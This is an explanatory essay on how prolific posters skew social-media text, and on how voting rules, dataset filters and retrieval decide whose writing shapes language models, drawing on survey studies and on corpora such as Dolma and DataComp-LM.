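# Representativeness of training data and the skew toward vocal users in AI systems

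## How people's words reach a language model, and what "representative" means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from text that people have written. Some of that text comes from social platforms and forums, where a small share of users, the vocal users, write most of the posts. Silent users read but seldom or never post. The vocal users' views can enter an AI system through the text developers train it on, the ratings people give its answers, and the web pages it looks up while answering. Whether the finished system still skews toward their views has to be tested, and the answer differs by route.

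The skew can start with who chooses to post, as it did with gun control on Twitter. Twitter's American users leaned Democratic, 60% to 35% by the Pew Research Center's figures. But *Quantifying participation biases on social media* (Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi, 2023) estimated that 59% of the people who posted about gun control were Republicans and 41% were Democrats. Tweets don't show a user's party, so the researchers inferred the party split from the opinions users expressed. National polls from 2019 gave the share of each group that thought controlling gun violence was more important than protecting gun rights: 86% of Democratic men, 92% of Democratic women, 20% of Republican men and 26% of Republican women. The researchers then used about 3 million tweets to estimate how many users took the pro-control side on eight poll questions, and looked for the mix of the four groups that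 would best account for the totals.

This method only works if Republicans who tweet about guns think much like Republicans who answer pollsters. If the tweeters in either party care more about gun rights than their fellow partisans do, the method will overestimate the number of Republicans, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. Even so, the tweets leaned further towards gun rights than Twitter's membership would predict, so they didn't represent the opinion of Twitter users, let alone of the country.

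### From a post to an answer

Developers first collect text by crawling the public web and buying access to some sources. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Developers then remove duplicates and spam and apply quality filters, which are rules or small classifiers that select the text to keep.

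The remaining text is used for pretraining. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model goes through an enormous number of them, adjusting its internal settings to get better at predicting the next one. This procedure takes no account of people, so someone who wrote a thousand of the remaining posts supplies a thousand examples, while someone who only read them supplies none.

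A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People (and increasingly other models) write example answers and compare pairs of answers, and developers use the resulting preference data to train the model to give answers that raters liked. The raters have their own views and may have little in common with the people who wrote the posts.

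Many chatbots also use retrieval, fetching current pages or posts while handling a question and writing the answer from them. This can give a single author a lot of influence. When the Washington Post tested chatbots on questions about the 2026 US election, ChatGPT cited one obscure website, which one man runs with the help of AI, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75% (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*).

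Vocal users do not have the same influence at every stage, as an episode from the early GPT models illustrates. On the Reddit forum r/counting, people count upwards together, one number per post. The most prolific of them, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives frequent strings a token of their own. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually build it separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. Several of the counters' usernames, among them SolidGoldMagikarp, thus became entries in the vocabulary of GPT-2, which later models inherited. Those models behaved bizarrely when someone typed the names. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, one of the posts that made the problem public, offered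 the likely reason, which was that a later filter had removed comments without complex text, so the names hardly ever appeared in the models' training data. Consistent with this, Land and Bartolo's tests found the SolidGoldMagikarp token badly under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other data. A few people's posts had shaped the vocabulary but were very probably missing from the text that the model learned from.

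### Representative of whom

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the statistical definition: a sample is representative of a population if it contains the population's key characteristics in similar proportions. It adds that nobody can show a sample is representative without knowing how those characteristics are distributed in the population. Representativeness is therefore a relation between a body of text, or a model's answers, and a particular population, so calling a dataset "representative" is incomplete without naming that population.

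Discussions of social media easily confuse at least four populations: all the people of a country or the world, the users of a platform, the users who post (on a given topic or at all), and the posts themselves, which a language model trains on. In the gun-control case, 60% and 35% describe Twitter's users, while 41% and 59% describe those who posted. No figure in the study describes the posts, because Pokhriyal and colleagues averaged each user's tweets before adding users together. A plain count of tweets might have given a third result.

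Different distortions arise between these populations. The familiar one, usually called selection bias, comes from who joins a platform. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) cites evidence that social media users have more education, higher incomes and more technical skill than non-users. It also points out that web crawls can miss whole communities, such as those that rely on radio or speak languages with little written text online.

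Even if a platform's members matched the census perfectly, a few of them could still write most of the posts. People differ in whether they choose to speak up on a topic, which Pokhriyal and colleagues call participation bias, and in how often they do so. In a mild case from *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), the top 1% of authors wrote 13.5% of the content in a sample of five Reddit communities.

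Engagement (likes, votes, replies and shares) also determines which posts other people see and, increasingly, which ones AI systems pick up. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an audit which found that Reddit's own AI search selected formal, highly upvoted comments more often than others. An author who posts once can gain from this as much as one who posts daily. Advertisers can gain too, since according to Novaknown, about 40 cents buys enough upvotes to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

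### The gap between people and posts

The effect of unequal posting has an exact expression. Give every person in a population a number for their view, say from −3 (strongly against a policy) to +3 (strongly for it), and count the posts that each of them writes. The mean view over people counts everyone once. The mean view over posts counts people by their output, so that someone who posts 36 times counts 36 times, which is activity weighting. The two means are related as follows:

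(mean view over posts) − (mean view over people) = Cov(activity, view) / (mean activity)

Cov stands for covariance, which is the average of activity times view, minus average activity times average view. It is positive if people whose views have higher numbers post more, negative if they post less, and zero if activity and view have no linear relation. The mean over posts equals the average of activity times view, divided by mean activity. Subtracting the mean view over people and putting both terms over mean activity gives a fraction with the covariance as its numerator.

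Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, give the same identity for friendships, with a person's number of friends in place of their number of posts. If happy people have more friends, they appear on more people's lists of friends, so your friends may be happier than the average person. Lee and Jo also split the covariance into its factors. In the terms used here, the gap is the product of the correlation between activity and view, the spread of activity relative to its mean, and the spread of views.

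Because these factors multiply, concentrated posting shifts the average only if how much people post is correlated with their views. If the heaviest posters hold the same mix of views as everyone else, the mean over posts will equal the mean over people, even if those posters write nearly everything. If there is a correlation, greater concentration makes the shift larger.

Frequent posters can distort the spread of views in the data even when they leave the average unchanged. Imagine 100 people. Ninety of them post once each, half holding the view −1 and half +1. The other ten post 36 times each, and five of them hold −3 and five +3. The mean is 0 whether one counts people or posts. But the ten write 360 of the 450 posts, so extreme views appear in 80% of posts although only 10% of people hold them. As a result, the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.8 across people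 and 7.4 across posts.

If seven of the ten instead hold +3 and three hold −3, the mean across people moves only slightly, to 0.12, but the mean across posts moves to 0.96.

| Heavy posters' views | Measure | Across 100 people | Across 450 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at −3, five at +3 | Mean view | 0 | 0 |
| Five at −3, five at +3 | Variance | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Three at −3, seven at +3 | Mean view | 0.12 | 0.96 |
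| Three at −3, seven at +3 | Share on the positive side | 52% | 66% |

The identity holds here. The covariance is 3.78 and mean activity is 4.5 posts, and 3.78 divided by 4.5 is 0.84, the difference between 0.12 and 0.96. The correlation behind this is only about 0.27. Because two heavy posters changed sides, an even split looks like a two-thirds majority in the posts.

Comments on Naver News, a South Korean portal, seem to show both patterns. *Network analysis reveals news press landscape and asymmetric user polarization* (2024) found that average commenting activity peaked at the two political extremes, and that conservative-leaning users wrote 2.75 million comments while users on the other side wrote 1.57 million. The gap between these totals is weaker evidence than it looks, since it could arise from there being more conservative commenters, even if each was no more active. The study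 also inferred users' leanings from where they commented, so it did not measure their views separately.

This difficulty is general, because the mean over people includes silent users, whose activity is zero and whose views were never written down. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) inferred Twitter users' opinions from retweets and had a similar problem. Its estimates for people who hardly took part could be noisy, so it also showed the distribution for the more active users alone. The missing half of the covariance has to come from outside the posts, usually from a survey, and Pokhriyal acknowledges in Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* that the gun-control method works only where survey data exist.

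More text does not help either. If activity can only be 0 or 1, as in a survey that people either answer or ignore, the identity reduces to one that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng set out in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018). The error of the survey's average equals the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, times √((N − n)/n), times the standard deviation of those answers, where N is the size of the population and n the number of respondents. When the population is large, even a tiny correlation can make a big sample far less accurate than its size suggests. Meng calculated that self-reports from 1% of eligible American voters, roughly 2.3 million people, estimated Donald Trump's 2016 vote share about as well as a true random sample of 400 would have.

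Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated COVID-19 vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points by May 2021. In April, its estimate was less accurate than a random sample of ten people would typically give. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people came much closer. Part of the error arose because the Facebook survey had too few people without college degrees, who were less likely to be vaccinated. A web crawl is far larger than any survey but no better protected against this kind of error.

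### Whether to want representative data at all

None of this shows that developers should train on text that matches the public. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, note that in machine learning "representative data" can mean data that proportionately matches some population, or data from which a system can learn patterns that hold up elsewhere. Data can fit the second meaning without fitting the first. A model that has to explain how vaccines work, or find a bug in a program, does better with text by the few people who know the subject. A doctor's assistant would be worse if its training text matched the public's beliefs about immunology. Some vocal users are vocal because they know a lot and like answering questions.

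I would be too quick to conclude that accuracy can simply replace representativeness, however.

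## Who writes most of what is posted on platforms

Researchers need a survey as well as the posts to compare vocal users with silent ones. For *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed a random sample of 2,427 American adults with public Twitter accounts. It also collected more than 1.1 million tweets that they posted between June 2018 and June 2019.

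*A small group of prolific users* (Hughes, 2019) is the source of the often repeated figure that 10% of users write 97% of political tweets. The figure is correct, but it leaves out organisations, users outside the United States and private accounts, and it counts a tweet as political only if it mentioned national politicians, parties, institutions or acts such as voting. Only 13% of the tweets met this definition, and the median user wrote none of them. On all subjects together, the most active 10% of users wrote 80% of tweets, according to a separate Pew study reported in *New Data From Pew Research on Adult Users of Twitter* (Price, 2019).

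Pew knew who its tweeters were, so it could compare the public's opinions of Donald Trump, then president, with those of the people who wrote the tweets. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting the two groups with strong views.

| View of Trump | US adults | Adults on Twitter | All tweets | Tweets on national politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 80% | 72% |
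| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 11% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 9% | 3% |

People who strongly disapproved of Trump outnumbered those who strongly approved by less than two to one among the public and by almost four to one among Twitter users. Strong disapprovers wrote about three times as many political tweets as strong approvers, so on this measure political tweets were slightly more balanced than the user base. Strong approvers were few, but a much larger share of their tweets was political. People without strong views made up 23% of the public but wrote 3% of political tweets. Pew did not classify what the tweets said about Trump, so the table shows only who wrote them.

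Who posts most also depends on the topic. People aged 65 and over wrote 10% of all tweets but 33% of political tweets, while people under 30 wrote 20% of all tweets but 4% of political ones.

### X, Reddit and news comments

Political posting on Twitter, which became X in 2023, shifted from Democratic toward Republican voters between 2020 and 2024. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) compares the two election years using the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US citizens, and weights respondents by how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posting was about 56 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republicans led by roughly 17 points, a swing of about 73, although Democrats still slightly outnumbered them among the platform's users. Many Democrats kept visiting but stopped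 posting. A collection of political tweets from 2020 and one from 2024 would therefore lean in opposite directions.

Total posting on X and Facebook fell by nearly half over the same period. Posting also became slightly more evenly spread among users, according to Törnberg's appendix, although he concludes that online discussion is becoming narrower and more extreme. His measure of concentration is rough because it counts someone who posts several times a day as posting 20 times a month, which understates how much the heaviest users post. The survey covered posting only on Facebook and X, so the same comparison isn't possible for TikTok or Reddit.

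*A lurking bias* (Vuorio and Horne, 2023) counted 49 million Reddit comments from January 2015. The most active 1% of commenters wrote 25% of them and the most active 10% wrote 68%, while 27% of commenters wrote only one comment that month. The paper tested an old rule of thumb that 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% write nearly everything. The figures fit the rule loosely at best, since the less active 90% of commenters still wrote about a third of the comments.

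Commenting on news was less concentrated in South Korea. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users on Naver News from 2008 to 2020. The most active tenth of these users wrote half of the comments. Concentration was highest in political news and on the most-read stories, and it rose in the weeks before presidential elections.

| Text | Who counts as a user | Share written by the top 10% |
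|---|---|---|
| Tweets on US national politics, 2018–19 | US adults with public accounts, including silent ones | 97% |
| Tweets with two hashtags from a dispute about video games, October 2014 | People who used the hashtags | 79% |
| Reddit comments, January 2015 | People who commented that month | 68% |
| Naver News comments, 2008–2020 | People who commented | 50% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Only 39% of the people in Pew's sample tweeted about national politics at all, so the 10% of the sample who wrote 97% of those tweets were about a quarter of those who wrote any. Naver's figure excludes readers who never commented, and including them would raise it.

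### Why some people post and others only read

Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, studied why some people stay silent by recruiting participants before the discussions began. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned them to six private Reddit communities of about 87 members each. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, the researchers posted 20 political statements for discussion, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants answered surveys before and after the four weeks and at the end of each week, so silent participants could also report what they thought of the discussion.

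Two communities ran without any intervention. In another two, members could earn $2 for every day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In the remaining two, members received reminders to stay civil, respectful and on topic, and the researchers switched on Reddit's automatic moderation filters.

The 331 people who commented wrote 5,819 comments, an average of about 17 each, and the most prolific wrote 114. The other 189 participants wrote nothing. When studying why people stayed silent, the researchers excluded anyone who neither commented nor answered a weekly survey after joining, because these people were probably ignoring the study.

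The researchers analysed separately what predicted whether a person commented at all and how much commenters wrote. No demographic trait significantly predicted silence, but silent members saw their group as more toxic and polarised and less respectful and knowledgeable than commenters did, and they enjoyed the discussions less. Among commenters, men wrote more, as did people with a strong interest in politics and people who already tended to comment online. Commenters who saw the group as toxic, polarised and ignorant also wrote more, although similar perceptions were associated with silence in the first analysis.

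The researchers scored every comment with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, and each community's scores correlated only weakly (0.15) with its members' perceptions. The perceptions still predicted participation after the researchers removed the part that the scores could explain. The direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who writes a lot gets into more arguments and may come to see the group as hostile for that reason.

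Payment made commenting significantly more even, but the effect was small given how generous the payment was. It also seems to have changed who wrote the most, as people in the paid communities who found the group respectful and constructive wrote more. The civility reminders had no detectable effect on participation or toxicity, but they were a weak test of moderation because they came without penalties and the comments were already mild, averaging 0.11 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* reports that the Israel–Gaza conflict produced the most toxic discussion.

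Neither intervention changed political attitudes relative to the control groups, and the opinions of silent and active members developed similarly over the four weeks. In an exploratory analysis, members whose earlier comments received more upvotes than downvotes tended to comment more the next day.

With only two communities per condition, chance differences between groups could easily hide a modest effect. The participants were mostly liberal, well educated and very interested in politics, and their comments were longer and less toxic than those they wrote elsewhere on Reddit. I trust the finding that participation is hard to equalise more than the finding that civility reminders do nothing.

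### More extreme, more hostile, or more interested

Vocal users could differ from other people by holding more extreme opinions, being more hostile, or just caring more about politics. Each of these would affect a body of text in a different way, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

There is fairly direct evidence that the heaviest political posters on Twitter were more extreme than other users. Hughes looked at the 6% of users in Pew's sample who had tweeted at least ten times and devoted at least a quarter of their tweets to national politics. These users wrote 73% of the political tweets, and 55% of them placed themselves near either end of an 11-point ideological scale, compared with 28% of users who tweeted but avoided politics. Barberá and Rivero estimated the ideology of 12,000 Spanish and 50,000 American users who tweeted about the candidates in Spain's 2011 general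 election and the 2012 US presidential election. In both countries, those furthest from the centre tweeted most. American conservatives were also more active than liberals.

Two recent papers generalize from such findings. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that the norms people pick up from social media are often more extreme than those offline, which gives people a false idea of what others accept. Van Bavel told Yang, Young and Vela of PBS News that people with extreme beliefs post "by far the most content". In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025) use the term "production–consumption gap" for the difference between those who write and those who read, and describe it as consistent across time, platforms and cultures. In their view, the gap can mislead observers about both how widely opinions vary and which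 way the majority leans. They worry that researchers who study posts then pass the error on to the public and policymakers. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, reports their suggestion that platforms show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it.

Both papers draw mainly on other people's studies, so they should not count as additional measurements. I think the claim that the gap is widespread is well supported, but the claim that it always favours extreme opinions is less certain, because the size of the difference depends a lot on which groups are compared. In Pew's sample, 67% of those who tweeted about politics at least twice in the year were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 63% of those who tweeted only about other things and 54% of those who hardly tweeted at all.

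Kim and Noh give the clearest figures on hostility. They used a language model to label samples of comments as civil, uncivil (insults and profanity) or hateful (attacks on a social group). Among the least active 40% of Naver commenters, 33% of comments were uncivil and 6% were hateful, compared with 45% and 15% among the most active 1%. Törnberg's data show a similar pattern on both X and Facebook, where people who felt much more warmly towards one party than the other posted about politics more often, and those with mixed feelings posted least. Among the political tweeters in Pew's data, 64% of the most prolific gave the opposing party a very cold rating, against about half of the rest.

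Vuorio and Horne found the opposite on Reddit. They counted positive and negative words in comments that mentioned Islam, Muslims or Arabs in January 2015, the month of the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The most active quarter of users wrote 91% of the comments but were less negative than the least active quarter during most of the month. A second analysis, of the dispute about video games, gave a similar result. Vuorio and Horne suggest that users who are regularly unpleasant run out of people willing to talk to them. Counting negative words is a crude way to measure hostility, since a sympathetic comment about a massacre can contain many of them. But the result is a good reason not to assume that heavy posters are always the angriest.

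Interest in politics is the most consistently supported predictor of how much people post. It predicted how much people wrote in Oswald's experiment, and Törnberg found that it rose from visitors to frequent users to political posters. In Hughes's figures, 92% of the most prolific political tweeters followed the news most of the time, compared with 53% of users who avoided politics. Interest alone doesn't necessarily shift the average opinion, but interested people also tend to be more partisan, and none of these studies separates interest from partisanship well. Oswald and colleagues, for instance, tested each possible predictor in a separate model, so they can't say whether interest would still matter among people with equally strong views.

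### How many users are hostile, and how many people think so

Ordinary readers see posts and have to guess how many people wrote them. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared such guesses with an earlier study's records of 18 months of Reddit. An account counted as toxic if it had posted at least one comment that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more, meaning roughly that nine in ten people would find it severely toxic. By this standard, 3.1% of active accounts were toxic, and they wrote 33.3% of all content on the site. The average toxic account therefore wrote about 16 times as much as the average non-toxic account.

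The third of content attributed to these accounts includes everything they wrote, most of which may have been harmless. The result also doesn't show that hostile people post more, because anyone who posts more has more chances to write a comment that scores as toxic. Suppose every comment had a one in a thousand chance of scoring as toxic. A person who wrote 10 comments would have a 1% chance of having their account labeled toxic, and a person who wrote 1,000 would have a 63% chance. Heavy posters would then be overrepresented among toxic accounts even though they were no more hostile than anyone else.

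The threshold matters as well. If a score of 0.5 is enough, the share of toxic accounts rises from 3.1% to 33.1%.

Lee and colleagues ran three surveys with 1,090 Americans in total. In the first, people guessed on average that 38% of accounts were toxic and that these accounts wrote 38% of the content. Their guess about content was close, but their guess about accounts was far too high. Across all three surveys, the average guess was about 41% of accounts, which is 8 points too high under the loosest threshold for calling an account toxic and further off under stricter ones. People also thought that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, but the study they were asked about had found 8.5%.

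Confusion about the word "toxic" does not explain the error. In the second survey, 185 people sorted 20 Reddit comments into toxic and non-toxic, and their labels mostly matched the program's. All but eight still overestimated the number of toxic accounts.

The third survey was an experiment with 611 people. One group made its guesses and then learned the actual figures, while a control group read about the history of Reddit. The corrected group felt more positive afterwards and saw less moral decline in the United States, though the evidence for the second effect was weaker (p = 0.02). It also had a more accurate idea of how many other Americans dislike harmful content. The researchers had expected the correction to reduce cynicism and raise trust in people generally, but it did neither. Because the control group read something neutral, some of the improvement in mood may have come simply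 from hearing good news.

### Who uses Reddit and X now

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), based on a survey of 5,022 adults, found that 26% use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use Reddit. The reverse is now true of X, which 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats use. Two years earlier, 20% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats used it. A separate Pew survey in early 2025 found that only 10% of adults visit X daily, while 24% visit TikTok daily.

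People who regularly get news on a platform are a smaller group, and perhaps closer to the audience for political posts. Pew Research Center gives these shares of US adults:

| Group | Regularly get news on X | Regularly get news on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17% | 13% |
| Women | 8% | 6% |
| Ages 18–29 | 21% | 18% |
| Ages 30–49 | 12% | 13% |
| Ages 50–64 | 11% | 5% |
| Ages 65 and over | 5% | 1% |
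| High school or less | 11% | 7% |
| Some college | 12% | 10% |
| College degree | 13% | 11% |

Men are about twice as likely as women to get news on either platform. None of these figures measures who posts, and Törnberg's results for X show how much the people who post can differ from the audience.

Studies that start from posts count accounts, and an account may not be a person. Pew's Twitter study avoids most of this problem because it began with survey respondents. Vuorio and Horne removed only the most clearly labelled bots. Kim and Noh searched the most active Naver accounts for near-identical comments and found few accounts that posted them in bulk. That check would miss bots that word each comment differently, which language models now make easy to do.

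Deleted posts are another gap in the data. Vuorio and Horne dropped comments whose author or text was missing, which probably removed many that users or moderators had deleted. If moderators delete the worst comments before anyone collects the data, heavy posters will look more polite than they were.

Most of this evidence is American. Pew, Törnberg, Lee and Oswald all surveyed people in the United States, and the only evidence from elsewhere comes from the Korean comments and the Spanish election. The direction of the skew on X reversed within four years in a single country, so there is little reason to expect the American pattern to hold in others.

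## How posts and votes become training text

Developers of language models discard much of the text they collect, so people who write a lot of posts do not necessarily supply a large share of the training text. With Reddit, what developers keep has often depended on votes. They can train on the posts themselves and use votes to choose which ones, or use votes on links to choose which outside web pages to train on. They can also treat highly voted answers as examples of good writing and train a small program to find similar pages across the web.

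### One Reddit thread in Dolma

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI trains its OLMo language models on data that anyone can inspect. In *Dolma* (2024), Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues describe an early version of that data, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, and explain how they selected it. About 3% of the tokens came from Reddit and 81% from web pages.

The researchers took Reddit threads from the Pushshift archive and made each comment a separate document. They had also tried joining the comments into a dialogue and joining the whole thread into one document. When they trained a small model on each format, separate comments gave the best benchmark results, perhaps because the formatting needed to join comments hurt performance. But a separate comment loses the question or claim it was replying to. For example, a reply to someone asking why rents in their city have gone up appears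 without that question.

The replies would then have fared as follows.

| Reply in the imagined thread | Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-line joke with 900 votes | Dropped | Comments need at least 500 characters |
| 800-character explanation with 40 votes | Kept | Passes every rule |
| 800-character objection with 1 vote | Dropped | Comments need at least 3 votes |
| Long answer that its author later deleted | Dropped | No posts deleted by authors or removed by moderators |
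| Long answer containing an email address | Dropped | No personal details |
| Long reply with one hateful sentence | Kept without that sentence | A classifier flags hateful and sexual content |
| Long joke that people paste into many threads | One copy kept | No duplicates |

The opening question is kept because posts that start a thread needed only 400 characters. The researchers had looked through a sample and judged these posts better than comments. They would have removed the whole thread if it had appeared in any of 26,123 communities that were banned, or were mainly sexual or otherwise "not safe for work".

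"Votes" here means upvotes minus downvotes. Soldaini and colleagues say they chose a threshold of three because low scores are more common among comments deep in a thread and content that tends to start emotional arguments. The threshold is not demanding, because Reddit automatically counts an author's own upvote and two more are enough if nobody downvotes.

None of these rules depends on who wrote a comment or how many others that person wrote. Since models train on tokens, an author's weight in the final text is:

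comments written × share that pass the rules × average length of those that pass

Someone who posts 1,000 one-line reactions contributes no words, while someone who posts 20 long explanations contributes 3,000 if 15 of them pass at 200 words each. If two people write equally long and equally popular comments, the one who writes more of them still counts for more. The rules therefore still favor prolific authors, but only those who write at length and win votes.

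Whether this makes the text more or less representative depends on whose comments fail. In the earlier example of 100 people, with seven heavy posters at +3 and three at −3, the average view was 0.12 across people and 0.96 across posts. If three-quarters of the heavy posters' comments are too short and everything else passes, the average across posts falls to 0.60. If instead no comments fail for length but readers vote down everything the three at −3 write, the average across posts rises to 2.21.

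A check in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the second case is realistic for partisan communities. To find Reddit users whose party they could be fairly sure of, the researchers chose people whose comments had positive average scores in r/Conservative or r/democrats. Five of them tested this method by reading a shuffled set of 50 positively scored comments and guessing each author's party. The majority guess matched the community 92% of the time. A rule that keeps upvoted comments from these forums will therefore keep mostly the local majority's view. The check did not include comments with negative scores, so it can't separate the effect of voting from the fact that mostly conservatives join r/Conservative.

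### Votes on links

OpenAI used Reddit votes differently for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The training set, WebText, consisted of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit users selected the pages, but other people wrote most of them.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined a public replica. Mainstream news dominated the replica. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most documents, about 1.5% each, and 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of all documents. The Reddit users who selected the documents were also unrepresentative of the public. In the 2016 figures the paper cites, 71% of Reddit users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal while 19% were conservative.

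A vocal Reddit user could therefore influence WebText by choosing links but not by arguing in the comments. Any resulting political skew would come from which newspapers young, liberal men liked to share, and it would appear in text written by professional journalists.

### Upvoted answers as a model of good text

For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web pages that resembled a reference set of Wikipedia, books and popular pages like those in WebText. DataComp-LM, a project that compares methods of selecting training text, later took many of its reference examples from Reddit comments.

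In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained their classifier on 400,000 examples. The 200,000 negative examples were random web pages. Of the 200,000 positive examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI models. The other 100,000 came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a community where people ask for simple explanations. Each was a question with its top-voted answer. The answer needed a score of at least 5, and the thread needed at least three comments. If answers tied, the researchers took the longest.

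The classifier uses the words on a page, and pairs of neighbouring words, to estimate how likely the page is to belong with the positive examples. Li and colleagues ran it over a web crawl that they had already cleaned of spam and duplicates, and kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. This produced 3.8 trillion tokens of training text from an original pool of 240 trillion.

An answer on r/ExplainLikeImFive can influence the training text without appearing in it. The classifier learns which words and phrases are typical of such answers, and this helps determine which pages are included, even pages by people who have never used Reddit. The selected pages do not necessarily share the answers' opinions, though vocabulary and opinion are not entirely separate.

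Li and colleagues chose these examples because they worked. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models on text selected in different ways and averaged the results over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Positive examples for the classifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's reference set | 37.5 |
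| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Web pages popular on Reddit | 34.7 |

Keeping 15% or 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the score to 39.8 and 38.7. These sizeable differences explain why developers filter so strictly. But the tasks test knowledge, reading and reasoning, so a filter could produce high scores on all of them while greatly changing the mix of opinions in the training text.

The Allen Institute adopted this filter for its next generation of models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the seven sources of OLMo 2's main pretraining data: web pages, two collections of scientific papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedias, and software. Reddit is no longer a separate source, but DataComp-LM's classifier selected the web pages. Reddit's voters therefore now influence the OLMo models through the classifier, which applies to far more text.

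Web pages also make up most (76.1%) of Dolma 3, the 5.9-trillion-token successor described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Scientific PDFs make up another 13.6%. In a mix like this, the method for choosing web pages matters much more than any rule for forum comments, though the chosen pages can still include forum pages.

### Whose writing the filters favour

To test whose writing passes GPT-3's filter, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school to census figures for its area, whereas most web text comes with no information about its authors.

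Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas received higher scores. Each of these effects was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score about one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree. Together, the traits in the analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher, but this correlation doesn't account for the other traits, and such counties are often urban and educated.

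Subject and style made more difference. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5. Accuracy made no detectable difference, as articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores.

Forum comments are usually short and full of "I" and "you", so this filter would probably have scored most of them low. Gururangan and colleagues tested a replica of the filter and caution that their results may not carry over to social media. Still, higher scores for long, impersonal text fit the filter's design, since its positive examples were books, encyclopedia entries and news.

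Newer filters select for "educational" text. A large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model is trained to predict those grades so that it can score the rest of the web with less compute. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three such filters.

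The rewritten pages scored higher on all three filters. On the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the filter. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

Some of this increase may be deserved, because a clearer page can teach more even if it contains the same facts. The original grades also seem generous. Students who graded 100 pages by the same criteria gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a language model did. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. When two people make the same point, their writing can still have different chances of reaching the training text because one of them writes like an encyclopedia.

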